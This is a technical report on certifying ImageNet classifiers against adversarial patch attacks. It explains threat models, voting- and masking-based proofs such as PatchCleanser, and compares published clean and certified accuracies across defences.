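# Measuring certified robustness to adversarial patches in ImageNet classifiers

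## Adversarial patches and what it means to certify an image

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image whose pixels an attacker has changed, leaving the rest of the image as it was, so that a classifier gives the wrong label. Researchers have built many defences against such patches, and some of these defences can prove that no patch up to a stated size will succeed on a given image. An image with such a proof is called certified. Researchers usually compare defences by counting how many images in a standard test set each one certifies, and the most common large test set is ImageNet.

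### The ImageNet test set

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs from the web. This report concerns the subset often called ImageNet-1k, which was used in a yearly competition described by Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. It has 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers keep private. Because outsiders cannot score their own classifiers on the hidden labels, most evaluate on the validation images, as Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) explain in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*. In work on patches, "the ImageNet test set" therefore means the 50,000 validation images, or a random sample of them when using the full set would take too much computation.

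The photographs come in many sizes. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021), a defence that later work often uses as a reference point, follows the common practice of resizing and cropping each one to 224 by 224 pixels before classifying it. The classifier returns one of the 1,000 labels, which counts as correct if it matches the photograph's single label in the dataset.

That label is sometimes a poor test of whether a classifier is right. Kisel and colleagues estimate that 15% to 21% of the validation images show objects from several classes, and they found that many of the images in the class "tiger cat" show tigers. Russakovsky and colleagues had found only 5 errors in 1,500 test images that they checked by hand. These findings are partly compatible, because a label can be correct without being the only correct answer. "Mouse" can be a correct label for a photograph of a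 desk that also shows a keyboard and a monitor, but a classifier that answers "monitor" is still marked wrong, and every ImageNet accuracy figure counts some answers like this as errors.

### The patch as a set of images

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, showed that an attacker can fool a classifier by putting a printed patch in a real scene. VGG16, a widely used ImageNet classifier, labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a small printed sticker beside the banana, the classifier returned "toaster" with 99% confidence. To make the sticker, they optimized its pixels over many training images, placing it at random positions, sizes and angles, to raise the average probability of "toaster". The resulting patch works in scenes the attacker has never seen. Their explanation is that a photograph may show many things but has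 only one label, so classifiers learn to pick out the most salient object, and the patch is more salient than any real object.

A sticker that must work on any image has to be fairly large. Brown and colleagues point out that much smaller changes are enough when the attacker targets one known image and accepts any wrong label. Certified defences assume this more dangerous attacker, who tailors the patch to the image, picks the best position and knows both the classifier and the defence in full.

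The threat model is the exact statement of which patches this attacker may use. In the notation of Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, lightly adapted, let *x* be a benign image, that is, an image as it stands in the test set. Let *P* be a grid of the same size with ones inside the patch region and zeros elsewhere, let 𝒫 be the collection of all allowed grids, and let *J* be a grid of ones. The attacker can produce any image in the set

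A(*x*) = { (*J* − *P*) ⊙ *x* + *P* ⊙ *z* : *P* in 𝒫, *z* any image }

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The part (*J* − *P*) ⊙ *x* keeps the original pixels outside the region, and *P* ⊙ *z* fills the region with whatever the attacker likes. So A(*x*) contains all images that equal *x* outside one allowed region and are arbitrary inside it. Its members are the patched images. A patched image to which the classifier gives a wrong label is a harmful image. Nothing stops the attacker from choosing *z* = *x*, so the benign image itself belongs to the set.

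In most ImageNet experiments, 𝒫 includes every possible position of a single square, and the defender knows an upper limit on the square's size. Xiang and colleagues reported results for squares covering 1%, 2% and 3% of the pixels. *CertMask* (2025) uses the same three sizes.

The 2% patch is the most common of these, and in practice it is a square of 32 by 32 pixels. An image of 224 by 224 has 50,176 pixels, and a square covering 2% of that area, or 1,003.5 pixels, would have a side of 31.7 pixels, which rounds up to 32. The patch then has 1,024 pixels, or 2.04% of the image. It looks bigger than 2% may sound because the percentage refers to area, while the patch's side is a seventh of the image's width. Rounding up also gives sides of 23 pixels for 1% and 39 for 3%.

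The percentage of an image that a patch covers also depends on the image's resolution. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) say a 42 by 42 pixel patch covers 2% of the image, which would be correct for a square image about 297 pixels wide. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, the same patch would cover 3.5%.

An attacker has an enormous number of options even with a patch that covers 2% of the image. An *n* by *n* square fits into an *m* by *m* image at (*m* − *n* + 1)² positions, so a 32 by 32 patch fits into a 224 by 224 image at 193², or 37,249, positions. The patch has 1,024 pixels with three colour values each. If each value can take 256 levels, there are 256 to the power 3,072 possible patches at each position, a number with about 7,400 digits.

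A certificate guarantees nothing about attacks outside the set. As Chiang and colleagues note, a guarantee for squares also covers any smaller shape that fits inside the square, because the attacker can leave some pixels unchanged. It does not cover two patches at once, or a strip of 5 by 200 pixels, which has a smaller area than the 32 by 32 square but does not fit inside it. A defender who worries about strips or pairs must add them to 𝒫 and prove robustness to them as well. A real sticker that casts a shadow on the object around it is also outside the set, since it changes pixels outside its own region.

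### Testing and proving

The obvious way to judge a defence is to attack it. The tester puts a patch somewhere on the image, adjusts the patch's pixels step by step to increase the classifier's error, and stops after, say, 100 steps. If this search finds a patch that gets past the defence, the defence has failed on that image. If it finds none, another position, a longer run or a better method might still have worked.

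A certificate covers every member of A(*x*), whatever method the attacker uses to find it. *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 17 certified defences, attributes the whole difficulty to this "for all" requirement. Nobody can try all the patches one by one, so the proof has to rely on a structural property of the defence, most often the labels that the classifier gives when parts of the image are blanked out.

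Researchers sought proofs of robustness because test results had been misleading. Two defences, Local Gradient Smoothing and Digital Watermarking, had kept about 70% and 50% accuracy on patched ImageNet images, but Chiang and colleagues cut both to around 10% with attacks that took the defence into account.

Attacks and certificates still belong together, because they bound the same unknown from opposite sides. Call the share of test images on which a defence withstands every allowed patch its robust accuracy. Nobody can compute this number directly. An attack gives an upper bound, since each image it breaks is certainly not robust. A certificate gives a lower bound:

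certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under a real attack

The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can be very wide. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) put PatchCleanser around an ordinary classifier for German road signs. The defence certified 4.8% of 2,000 test images, but it labelled 74.6% of the 2,000 correctly when the researchers added real patches. It certified so few because the proof requires the classifier to recognise a sign with parts of it blanked out, and a blank over the centre hides the digits that distinguish a limit of 30 from one of 80. After the researchers trained the classifier on signs with such blanks, the defence certified 60.0% of the images and labelled 85.7% correctly with patches added.

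The upper figures probably overstate robustness. Saxena and colleagues optimised their patches against the undefended classifier, at one random position per image, and an attacker who targeted the defence itself could well do better. The certified figures don't depend on which attack is used.

### Recovery and detection

Defences offer two different guarantees. A recovery defence returns the right label even when a patch is present. Think of a driverless car that comes up to a stop sign with a sticker on it. There is nobody on board to ask, so the car needs the answer "stop". If D is the defended classifier and *y* the true label, the guarantee for an image *x* is

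D(*x*′) = *y* for every *x*′ in A(*x*).

Because *x* is itself in A(*x*), a recovery defence can only certify images that it labels correctly without a patch.

A detection defence raises a warning whenever a patch has produced a wrong label. Here the everyday case is a bag scanner at a checkpoint. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, give the example of a revolver with graffiti on it that the classifier takes for a tin-opener. If the system warns, a guard opens the bag, and it hardly matters what the label was. If *f* is the base model, meaning the ordinary classifier underneath the defence, the guarantee is

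if *f*(*x*′) ≠ *y*, then the defence warns on *x*′, for every *x*′ in A(*x*).

Detection is easier to achieve than recovery, since the defence only has to notice an attack, not correct the label. Xiang and colleagues therefore caution against directly comparing the certified figures of the two kinds of defence. They also object that an attacker can force a detection defence to raise warnings constantly. This is a nuisance at a checkpoint with enough guards, but for a driverless car it may be as bad as a wrong label.

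Another weakness of the detection guarantee is that it doesn't limit false warnings. A defence that warned on every image would satisfy the guarantee but be useless. Certified detection figures therefore mean little without the rate at which the defence warns on benign images.

### Sound but incomplete

A certification procedure takes a benign image, its true label and the threat model, and returns yes or no. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the standard definitions of soundness and completeness. A procedure is sound if the guarantee holds whenever it returns yes, and complete if it returns yes whenever the guarantee holds.

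The usual patch certificates are sound but incomplete. They never certify an image wrongly, but they miss some images that no patch could break. A negative answer therefore means only that the image is "possibly vulnerable", as a comment in PatchCleanser's pseudocode puts it.

By contrast, an attack used as a verifier is complete but not sound, as Szász and colleagues observe. Suppose a tester passes every image that the attack fails to break. Every safe image will pass, because the attack has nothing to find, but so will every unsafe image that the attack was too weak to break.

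A procedure with both properties would be better, but complete verification of neural networks is NP-complete, according to *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness. This means that no known method handles every case in a time that stays manageable as the network grows.

Soundness comes with two qualifications, one of which concerns arithmetic. Proofs usually treat the network as an exact mathematical function, but real computers round, and the order of operations can change the result. In double precision, for example, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Szász and colleagues built networks that behaved differently depending on such details, and these networks fooled all the verifiers they tested. Those verifiers compute bounds through the network, whereas most patch defences certify images in other ways. Still, a proof that rests on blanked-out images assumes that identical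 pixels always receive the same label, and a machine that adds numbers in a varying order might give them different labels.

The other qualification is that the guarantee applies only to labelled test images. The certification procedure needs the true label, so it runs before the classifier is deployed. An image that arrives later has no label and may already contain a patch. Xiang and colleagues state that their certified accuracy estimates how robust the defence will be in use and does not guarantee robustness for individual images in the wild.

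### The quantities

Clean accuracy is the share of benign test images that the classifier, with its defence in place, labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share of all test images that it labels correctly and for which the guarantee is proved. The certified ratio is the share of all test images for which the guarantee is proved, whether or not the classifier labels the benign image correctly. The uncertified share can mean one minus the certified ratio or one minus certified accuracy, and these can differ a good deal.

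Three more quantities apply only to detection defences. The false alert ratio is the share of correctly labelled benign images on which the defence warns. Silent accuracy is the accuracy on benign images that raise no warning. The false silent ratio is the share of wrongly labelled benign images that raise no warning.

The last two come from running actual attacks. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attack achieves the attacker's goal, and it depends heavily on which images the tester chose to attack. The defence success ratio is the share of attacked images for which the defence caught every harmful image the attack produced.

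## How a defence proves that no patch can succeed on an image

Every certified figure is a count of images that pass a check. Nearly all defences that work on ImageNet use one of three checks, and all three rely on the same fact. If a copy of an image is blank wherever the patch sits, the attacker cannot influence that copy, so the classifier gives it the same label as it would without an attack.

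### Voting

A voting defence shows the classifier small pieces of the image, one at a time, and returns the label that the most pieces receive. *CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a picture of a panda cut into five pieces, of which a patch can touch at most two. The classifier labels all five pieces "panda". An attacker can change two of those votes to "cat", but "panda" still wins three to two.

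In general, let *n*(*c*) be the number of pieces that receive label *c*, and let Δ be the largest number of pieces that a single allowed patch can touch. In the worst case, the attacker takes Δ votes from the leading label *w* and gives them all to one rival. So no patch can change the result if

*n*(*w*) > *n*(*c*) + 2Δ for every other label *c*.

After the attack, *w* has at least *n*(*w*) − Δ votes and *c* has at most *n*(*c*) + Δ, so *w* still has more. The required lead is 2Δ because each switched vote takes one vote from the leader and gives one to the rival.

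In *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, Salman, Jain and colleagues apply this to ImageNet with a scheme that Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi introduced in 2020. Each piece is a column strip 19 pixels wide and 224 pixels high, and the rest of the copy is blank. A strip can start at any of the 224 columns, wrapping from the right edge to the left if necessary, so there are 224 votes.

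To find Δ, suppose the patch has width *m* and occupies columns *j* to *j* + *m* − 1. A strip of width *b* that starts at column *i* occupies columns *i* to *i* + *b* − 1. The two overlap when *i* is at least *j* − *b* + 1 and at most *j* + *m* − 1. That range contains *m* + *b* − 1 columns, so

Δ = *m* + *b* − 1.

For a 32-pixel patch and 19-pixel strips, Δ is 50, and the leading label must be ahead by more than 100 of the 224 votes. If only two labels receive votes, the narrowest sufficient result is 163 to 61.

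The formula does not include the patch's height, because every strip runs from the top of the image to the bottom. The same certificate therefore holds for a patch 32 pixels wide and as tall as the whole image, although papers report it as a certificate against a square covering 2% of the image.

The formula also limits how large a patch the defence can certify against. Even if all 224 strips agree, the lead is only 224, so Δ can be at most 111 and the patch at most 93 pixels wide. Consistent with this limit, *PatchCleanser* (Xiang et al.) reports that Levine and Feizi's defence certified no ImageNet images against a 96-pixel patch.

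Running the classifier 224 times per image is slow, and a strip that shows 8.5% of the image is hard to recognise. Salman and colleagues eased both problems with a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of small squares and can skip the blank ones. Voting on a batch of 1,024 images took 149.5 seconds with ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and 31.5 seconds with a larger transformer. Using only every tenth strip cut the time to 3.2 seconds. That leaves about 22 votes, and a patch touches about five of them whether it is 23 or 32 pixels wide. This is probably why the faster version certified the same share of images, 36.9%, against patches covering 1% and 2% of the image.

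A wide lead proves that a patch cannot change the predicted label, but that label may still be wrong, so an image counts towards certified accuracy only if the predicted label is also the true one.

### Counting votes position by position

The 2Δ rule is often too pessimistic because it assumes that every piece the patch touches had voted for the leader. Some may have already voted for the rival, and the attacker gains nothing by capturing those. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more exact count, which several earlier defences had used. At each patch position, the true label keeps only the votes from pieces that the patch does not touch, while each rival gets its own untouched votes plus a vote from every touched piece. The image passes if the true label is ahead of every rival at every position.

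Suppose 150 of the 224 strips vote for the true label and 74 for a single rival. The lead is 76, so the image fails the 2Δ rule. Suppose also that the two labels are mixed evenly enough along the image that no 50 neighbouring strips contain more than 37 votes for the true label. The worst possible patch then switches 37 votes, and the true label still wins by 113 to 111, so counting by position certifies the image.

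Counting by position also certifies every image that passes the 2Δ rule, because a patch never touches more than Δ pieces. The gain over that rule depends on the image. Neighbouring strips show nearly the same pixels and will tend to vote alike, so votes as well mixed as in this example are probably rare.

An image also fails certification if a patch could change the prediction from just one position. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, four pieces vote "panda" and the rightmost piece votes "cat". "Panda" still wins three to two if a patch covers the two rightmost pieces, but loses three to two if it covers the two leftmost.

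### One-mask agreement

Voting gives the classifier only small pieces of the image, whereas masking blanks out one region at a time and leaves most of the image visible. The defender needs a covering mask set, in which every allowed patch lies wholly inside the blank region of at least one mask. A mask *M* is a grid with zeros in the blank region and ones elsewhere, so *x* ⊙ *M* is a masked copy of the image *x*.

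A detection defence of this type classifies the whole image and all its masked copies. It returns the label of the whole image and warns if any masked copy receives a different label. To certify a benign image, researchers check that all its masked copies receive the true label *y*, in which case the image is called consistent.

The proof is short. Let *x*′ be any patched version of a consistent image *x*.

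1. Some mask *M* in the set hides the whole patch.
2. Since *x* and *x*′ differ only inside the patch, the two masked copies are identical: *x*′ ⊙ *M* = *x* ⊙ *M*.
3. The classifier labels *x* ⊙ *M* correctly, because *x* passed the check. So it also gives *x*′ ⊙ *M* the label *y*.
4. If the classifier gives *x*′ itself a wrong label, that label differs from *y*, and the defence warns.

The attacker may control the labels of all the other masked copies, but a single disagreement still triggers the warning.

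The check does not use the classifier's label for the whole benign image. If the classifier gets that image wrong but labels all its masked copies correctly, the image counts towards the certified ratio but not towards certified accuracy, and the defence warns on it even without an attack. The condition is also stricter than necessary, since HiCert, a later defence, certifies some inconsistent images by also using the classifier's confidence.

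Minority Reports, a detection defence from 2020, slid a mask over every position in the image. Han, Xu and colleagues (2021) calculated in *ScaleCert* that checking one ImageNet image against a 2% patch this way takes 36,481 model runs, or about 49 seconds on a V100, a data-centre graphics processor.

### Covering the image with fewer masks

A mask that is larger than the patch hides many patch positions at once, so the defender can do with far fewer masks. Xiang and colleagues give a formula for this. If the image has side *n*, the patch has side *p*, and the defender wants *k* masks along each axis, then the step *s* from one mask to the next and the side *m* of each mask are

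*s* = ⌈(*n* − *p* + 1) / *k*⌉ and *m* = *p* + *s* − 1,

where the brackets mean rounding up. To see why no patch slips through, take a mask that starts at column 0 and the next one at column *s*. The first mask ends at column *p* + *s* − 2. A patch that sticks out beyond it must start at column *s* or later, and there the next mask takes over.

For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image and six masks per axis, the step is 33 pixels and each mask is 64 pixels square. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160 along each axis, which makes 36 masks. The last step is shorter so that the mask stays inside the image. At about 95% of patch positions, exactly one of the 36 masks hides the whole patch.

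The proofs require only that each allowed patch fits inside at least one mask, so the same method works for other threat models. To handle all rectangles of up to 1% of the image, Xiang and colleagues use masks for six shapes, from 5 by 224 to 224 by 5 pixels, and show that every such rectangle fits inside one of the six. This extra protection lowered certified accuracy from 68.2% to 49.8% on a sample of 500 images.

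If the real patch is larger than the defender assumed, the masks may not cover it completely, in which case the proof fails. A voting defence is more flexible because it counts votes the same way for any patch size. Researchers can therefore certify the same classifier against several sizes just by recalculating Δ.

### Two-mask correctness

When masked copies of an image get different labels, a detection defence can flag the image but can't determine which label is right. Taking the majority label would be unsafe, because if only one of 36 masks hides the patch, the attacker may control the labels of the other 35 copies and outvote the true label 35 to one.

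PatchCleanser resolves the disagreement with a second round of masks. Its prediction algorithm has three steps:

1. Label all 36 masked copies. If they agree, return their label.
2. If they disagree, find the majority label, and take each mask whose copy received some other label. Keep that mask in place and add each of the 36 masks on top of it in turn. If all the resulting copies agree, return their label.
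3. If no minority mask passes this test, return the majority label from the first round.

If the first mask hides the patch, the rest of the image is clean. Adding a second mask seldom changes the label of such an image, so the copies in the second round usually agree. If the first mask misses the patch, one of the second masks will hide it, and the label is likely to change.

The condition for certifying a benign image is called two-mask correctness. It requires

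*f*(*x* ⊙ *M*₀ ⊙ *M*₁) = *y* for all masks *M*₀ and *M*₁ in the set.

The two masks may be the same one, so the condition includes every singly masked copy. Suppose a benign image *x* satisfies it, an attacker adds a patch to make *x*′, and *M*\* is a mask that hides the patch. Any copy of *x*′ that includes *M*\*, with or without a second mask, is identical to the same copy of *x*, so the classifier labels it *y*. The proof that the algorithm returns *y* takes each step in turn:

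- **Step 1 cannot return a wrong label.** The copy with *M*\* receives the label *y*. If all 36 copies agree, they agree on *y*.
- **Step 2 cannot return a wrong label.** Whichever mask the algorithm keeps in place, it adds *M*\* on top at some point, and that copy receives the label *y*. If all the copies agree, they agree on *y*.
- **Step 3 cannot return a wrong label.** Suppose the majority label were wrong. Then *M*\*, whose copy has the label *y*, would be one of the minority masks. All its second-round copies would also have the label *y*, so step 2 would already have returned *y*.

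The proof makes no assumption about how the classifier behaves on copies that show the patch, and it holds for any type of classifier.

Two-mask correctness is stricter than the condition for detection because it requires the classifier to be correct under every pair of masks as well as every single mask. With the same classifier and masks, every image that PatchCleanser certifies for recovery is also a consistent image, so a detection defence would certify it too.

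A patched version of a certified image can still reach step 3, where it gets the right label, so the user can't treat reaching step 3 as a sign of trouble. Zhou and colleagues fixed this in *CrossCert* by running the second round on every mask, not only those with minority labels. For such an image, the algorithm then always reaches *M*\* and returns the right label by step 2. If an image reaches step 3 in this version, it is not a patched version of any image that the defence could have certified, so the defence can warn the user.

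### The cost in model runs

A set of 36 masks gives 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 different pairs, since the order of the masks makes no difference. Certifying one image takes one model run for each pair and each single mask, or 630 + 36 = 666 runs. The check can stop at the first wrong label, so images that fail take fewer runs than images that pass. *MRCert* (Zhou et al.) reports that certifying the entire ImageNet validation set with PatchCleanser takes 38 to 40 hours.

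Fewer masks would save time, but each mask would have to be larger. The formula above gives these values for a 32-pixel patch:

| Number of masks | Side of each mask | Share of the image under one mask | Model runs to check all single masks and pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 128 pixels | 32.7% | 10 |
| 9 | 96 pixels | 18.4% | 45 |
| 16 | 80 pixels | 12.8% | 136 |
| 25 | 70 pixels | 9.8% | 325 |
| 36 | 64 pixels | 8.2% | 666 |
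| 37,249 | 32 pixels | 2.0% | about 694 million |

With four masks, the classifier has to recognise the object when two masks together hide up to 63% of the image, and each of the four may hide a part needed to recognise it. Xiang and colleagues found that going from 4 masks to 36 raised certified accuracy from 44.3% to 62.2%, but also raised the time to classify one image from 79 to 672 milliseconds. The gains levelled off as the number of masks grew, so they chose 36 as the default.

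Classifying an image in use usually takes much less computation than certifying it. A single run of the same classifier takes 16.7 milliseconds, so 672 milliseconds corresponds to about 40 runs. Most benign images therefore seem to need few or no runs beyond the first round. An attacker can force more runs, up to all 666, by causing many disagreements.

Xiang and colleagues also propose a variant, challenger masking, that avoids this. It starts with one mask, picks a second whose copy has a different label, and applies both at once. If the resulting copy receives the label of one of the two, the algorithm keeps that mask and discards the other. If it receives a third label, the algorithm discards the newly picked mask. It then compares the remaining mask with another in the same way, until only one label is left. Each mask is newly picked at most once, so 36 masks need at most 71 runs. Two-mask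 correctness is again enough for a proof, because a mask that hides the patch is never discarded. But the variant relies on a single doubly masked copy in each round, whereas the standard algorithm requires all of them to agree, and the variant makes more mistakes on benign images.

Defending against more than one patch takes far more computation. With two patches, a pair of masks replaces each single mask, so the check has to cover up to four masks at once. For a set of 36 masks, that would take 66,711 runs per image. *MRCert* also checks three and four masks at a time, but does so to certify images that may already carry a patch.

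### ScaleCert and the masks it skips

The masking proofs described so far all need the classifier's label for every mask in the set. ScaleCert, a detection defence, tries to run the classifier fewer times by skipping masks that should make no difference. It keeps only the most active neurons in an early layer, such as the top 10% or 20%, and sets the others to zero. Han and colleagues chose this design because the patches they studied produced a tight cluster of very active neurons in the first layer, while the active neurons in benign images were more spread out.

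The surviving neurons depend only on certain pixels of the image. ScaleCert classifies only the masked copies whose masks overlap those pixels. It certifies the image if all of these copies receive the true label.

The proof requires that a skipped mask leave the label unchanged, which is true only if the same neurons survive with the mask in place. A blank square creates artificial edges, and neurons that respond to these edges might become active enough to displace others. Han and colleagues guard against this by also blanking the early-layer neurons in the masked region. This works if they blank every neuron whose input includes any part of the square. If neurons along the border keep their values, a skipped mask could change the label without the check detecting it.

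Han and colleagues concede that their algorithm may fail on "rare examples that violate our assumption", and they describe their certified accuracy as a lower bound for this reason. It is a lower bound only if all of these examples fail the check, in which case the defence misses some safe images, as every incomplete certificate does. If some of them pass, the certified accuracy is too high.

The reported figures may still be sound. In their tests with a 2% patch, Han and colleagues list 25 masks of 77 pixels, 36 of 64 pixels or 64 of 58 pixels. PatchCleanser's method needs exactly these numbers of masks to cover the whole image. If ScaleCert ran the full grid in these tests, the ordinary one-mask proof applies without any assumption about neurons. The saving over 36,481 runs would then have come from using larger masks, which is possible without removing any neurons.

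### CertMask and the label that appears *k* times

*CertMask* presents a recovery defence that needs only one round of masks. The defence places the masks so that each patch lies inside *k* of them, with *k* = 6 in the main experiments. If all masked copies receive the same label, it returns that label. If the labels differ and some label appears exactly *k* times, it returns that label. Otherwise, it returns the majority label.

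The *k* copies that hide the patch are meant to receive the true label, while the attacker controls the rest. Choosing the label that appears exactly *k* times gives the true label only if the patch changes the label of every copy in which any of it is visible, and no wrong label also appears exactly *k* times. An attacker has no reason to make either condition hold.

The attacker can succeed by changing only a few labels. By the paper's formula, the settings for a 2% patch require 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks. Suppose the classifier labels all 1,176 masked copies of a banana photograph correctly, and the attacker then adds a patch that changes the label of exactly six copies to "toaster". "Banana" now has 1,170 votes and "toaster" has six, so the rule returns "toaster". A certificate has to prove that no such patch exists, even if one may be hard to find.

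A cruder attack also works at some positions, because the masks do not cover every patch exactly six times. Under the published layout, a 32-pixel patch centred at column 24 and row 24 lies inside 12 masks. If the attacker turns all the other copies into "toaster", "banana" appears 12 times and no label appears exactly six times, so the rule falls back on the majority label and returns "toaster".

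*CertMask* contains four theorems, with full proofs in an appendix, but none of them rules out these attacks. They establish when a mask covers a patch, how many masks it takes to cover every position once or *k* times, and how close one of the layouts comes to the minimum. The theorems concern only the geometry of masks and patches, not the classifier's labels or the rule for choosing among them, so they cannot show that the returned label is right.

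No rule that uses only the labels from one round can solve the problem. Suppose there are two photographs, one of a banana and one of a toaster, whose masked copies all receive the right label. An attacker then puts a patch in the top left corner of the banana photograph and another in the bottom right corner of the toaster photograph. Either photograph could now produce "banana" for the masks over the top left corner and "toaster" for all the others, because the masks that hide the patch give the true label and the attacker controls the rest. The rule must return the same answer for both photographs, so it is wrong for one of them. PatchCleanser's second round supplies the information needed to tell them apart.

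*CertMask* reports a certified accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet against a 2% patch, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser. It gives no step-by-step certification procedure, so it's unclear what the figure counts. It may count images whose masked copies all receive the true label, which is the condition for detection. This is consistent with the results against a 3% patch, where certified accuracy fell from 78.6% to 74.0% as *k* rose from 1 to 6, since a test that every copy must pass gets harder as the number of masks grows. If this reading is right, the figure validly certifies a defence that warns of a patch, but not one that restores the label.

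The claimed saving in time is also doubtful. *CertMask* describes its computation as proportional to the number of masks, and PatchCleanser's as proportional to the square of that number. But PatchCleanser uses only 36 masks, while *CertMask* uses 1,176. PatchCleanser therefore needs at most 666 runs, fewer than a single round of *CertMask*.

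## Clean and certified accuracy of defences that restore the label

Researchers judge a recovery defence mainly by its clean accuracy on ordinary photographs and its certified accuracy, the share of images for which it provably returns the right label whatever patch an attacker adds.

### What the two scores count

For PatchCleanser and a 2% patch, Xiang and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 83.9% and a certified accuracy of 62.1%. On 50,000 validation images, PatchCleanser therefore labels about 41,950 correctly when there is no patch, and about 31,050 of those are certified. The other 10,900 are not certified, so a patch may or may not be able to change their labels. The remaining 8,050 images get a wrong label even without a patch.

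Accuracy under the worst allowed patch lies between the two scores. It cannot fall below 62.1%, because no allowed patch changes the labels of the certified images, and it cannot exceed 83.9%, because the attacker may also leave an image unchanged.

A defence with poor clean accuracy can't have good certified accuracy. Before PatchCleanser, the best clean accuracy of any certified recovery defence on ImageNet was about 55%. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy is higher than 55%.

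Clean accuracy here is that of the defended system, which can differ from the base model's. PatchCleanser's base model, a vision transformer called ViT-B, labels 84.8% of the images correctly on its own, 0.9 points more than PatchCleanser does. They differ because PatchCleanser takes its label from masked copies of the image and never classifies the whole image. If one mask hides the mouse on a desk, the base model may label that copy "monitor", along with every copy that adds a second mask, and PatchCleanser then returns "monitor". PatchCleanser also corrects some of the base model's errors, when the model mislabels the whole image but labels all the masked copies correctly.

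Voting defences lose much more clean accuracy. In tests by Salman and colleagues, ViT-B labelled 81.8% of the images correctly without voting, but only 69.3% when it voted on strips 19 pixels wide. Widening the strips to 37 pixels raised clean accuracy to 73.2% and lowered certified accuracy only from 38.3% to 38.2%.

Larger patches lower both clean and certified accuracy, but they lower certified accuracy far more. PatchCleanser needs larger masks for larger patches, yet its clean accuracy stays above 80% even when the masks are sized for a patch of 112 by 112 pixels, a quarter of the image. Its certified accuracy falls from 66.4% for a 1% patch to 59.0% for a 3% patch, 46.1% for a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and 20.5% for one of 112 by 112. Certified accuracy also depends on the number of patches. On a sample of 500 images, Xiang and colleagues certified 63.2% against one 2% patch but only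 45.8% against two 1% patches, although the attacker controls the same number of pixels in both cases.

### Published results for a 2% patch

Clipped BagNet, PatchGuard and BagCert are early defences that use BagNet, a convolutional network in which each feature depends on only a small part of the image, so a patch can corrupt only a few features. Smoothed ViT, ECViT and ViP are vision-transformer versions of de-randomized smoothing, Levine and Feizi's strip-voting defence. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PATCHCURE*, compared most of these defences with a new one, PatchCURE. The ECViT and ViP figures below come from that comparison.

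| Defence | Year | Base model | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | 2020 | BagNet | 49.5% | 7.1% |
| De-randomized smoothing | 2020 | ResNet | 44.4% | 14.0% |
| PatchGuard | 2021 | BagNet | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| BagCert | 2021 | BagNet | 45.3% | 22.7% |
| PatchCleanser | 2021 | ViT-B | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| Smoothed ViT | 2022 | ViT-B | 69.3% | 38.3% |
| ViP | 2022 | Vision transformer | 75.8% | 40.4% |
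| ECViT | 2022 | Vision transformer | 78.6% | 41.7% |
| PatchCURE, fastest version | 2023 | ViT-B | 78.3% | 44.2% |
| PatchCURE, most robust version | 2023 | ViT-B | 82.5% | 61.6% |
| PatchCleanser with Greedy Cutout training | 2023 | ViT-B | 82.0% | 63.1% |
| CertMask | 2025 | ViT-B | 84.5% | 75.5% |

*CertMask* reports the highest certified accuracy, 75.5%, but its theorems do not prove that the returned label is correct. The figure may count images that meet the condition for detection, since it is close to the 74.3% that Xiang and colleagues certified for a detection defence with PatchCleanser's masks.

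*Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (Saha, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports the highest figure in the table apart from CertMask's, 63.1%. It keeps PatchCleanser's proof and changes only how the classifier is trained. Its appendix also lists 63.8% against a 3% patch for a version of the training that needs more compute. A 2% square fits inside a 3% square, so that certificate also holds against the 2% patch, and 63.8% is arguably the best supported result. According to the caption, this version needed too much compute to train on ImageNet, but the caption probably refers to an even more demanding version, whose entry is blank. Both figures are less than two points above PatchCleanser's from 2021.

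Xiang and colleagues, the Princeton group behind PatchCleanser, released a public ranking of such results, *Leaderboard*, in March 2022 and still maintain it. It covers a single 2% square patch on ImageNet, separates recovery from detection, and sorts the defences by certified accuracy. A copy from February 2025 predates CertMask, so it is useful for comparing earlier defences but doesn't show which one leads now.

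PatchCleanser's code earned the "reproduced" badge in April 2022 in the USENIX Security conference's artifact evaluation, in which reviewers run a paper's code to check whether it gives the published results.

### How precise the percentages are

A certified accuracy on the validation set is an exact count for those 50,000 images. As an estimate for similar photographs in general, it has a sampling error. If a share *p* of *N* randomly drawn images passes the check, the 95% margin is about

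±1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*)

With *p* = 0.621 and *N* = 50,000, this gives ±0.43 percentage points, or a range from about 61.7% to 62.5%.

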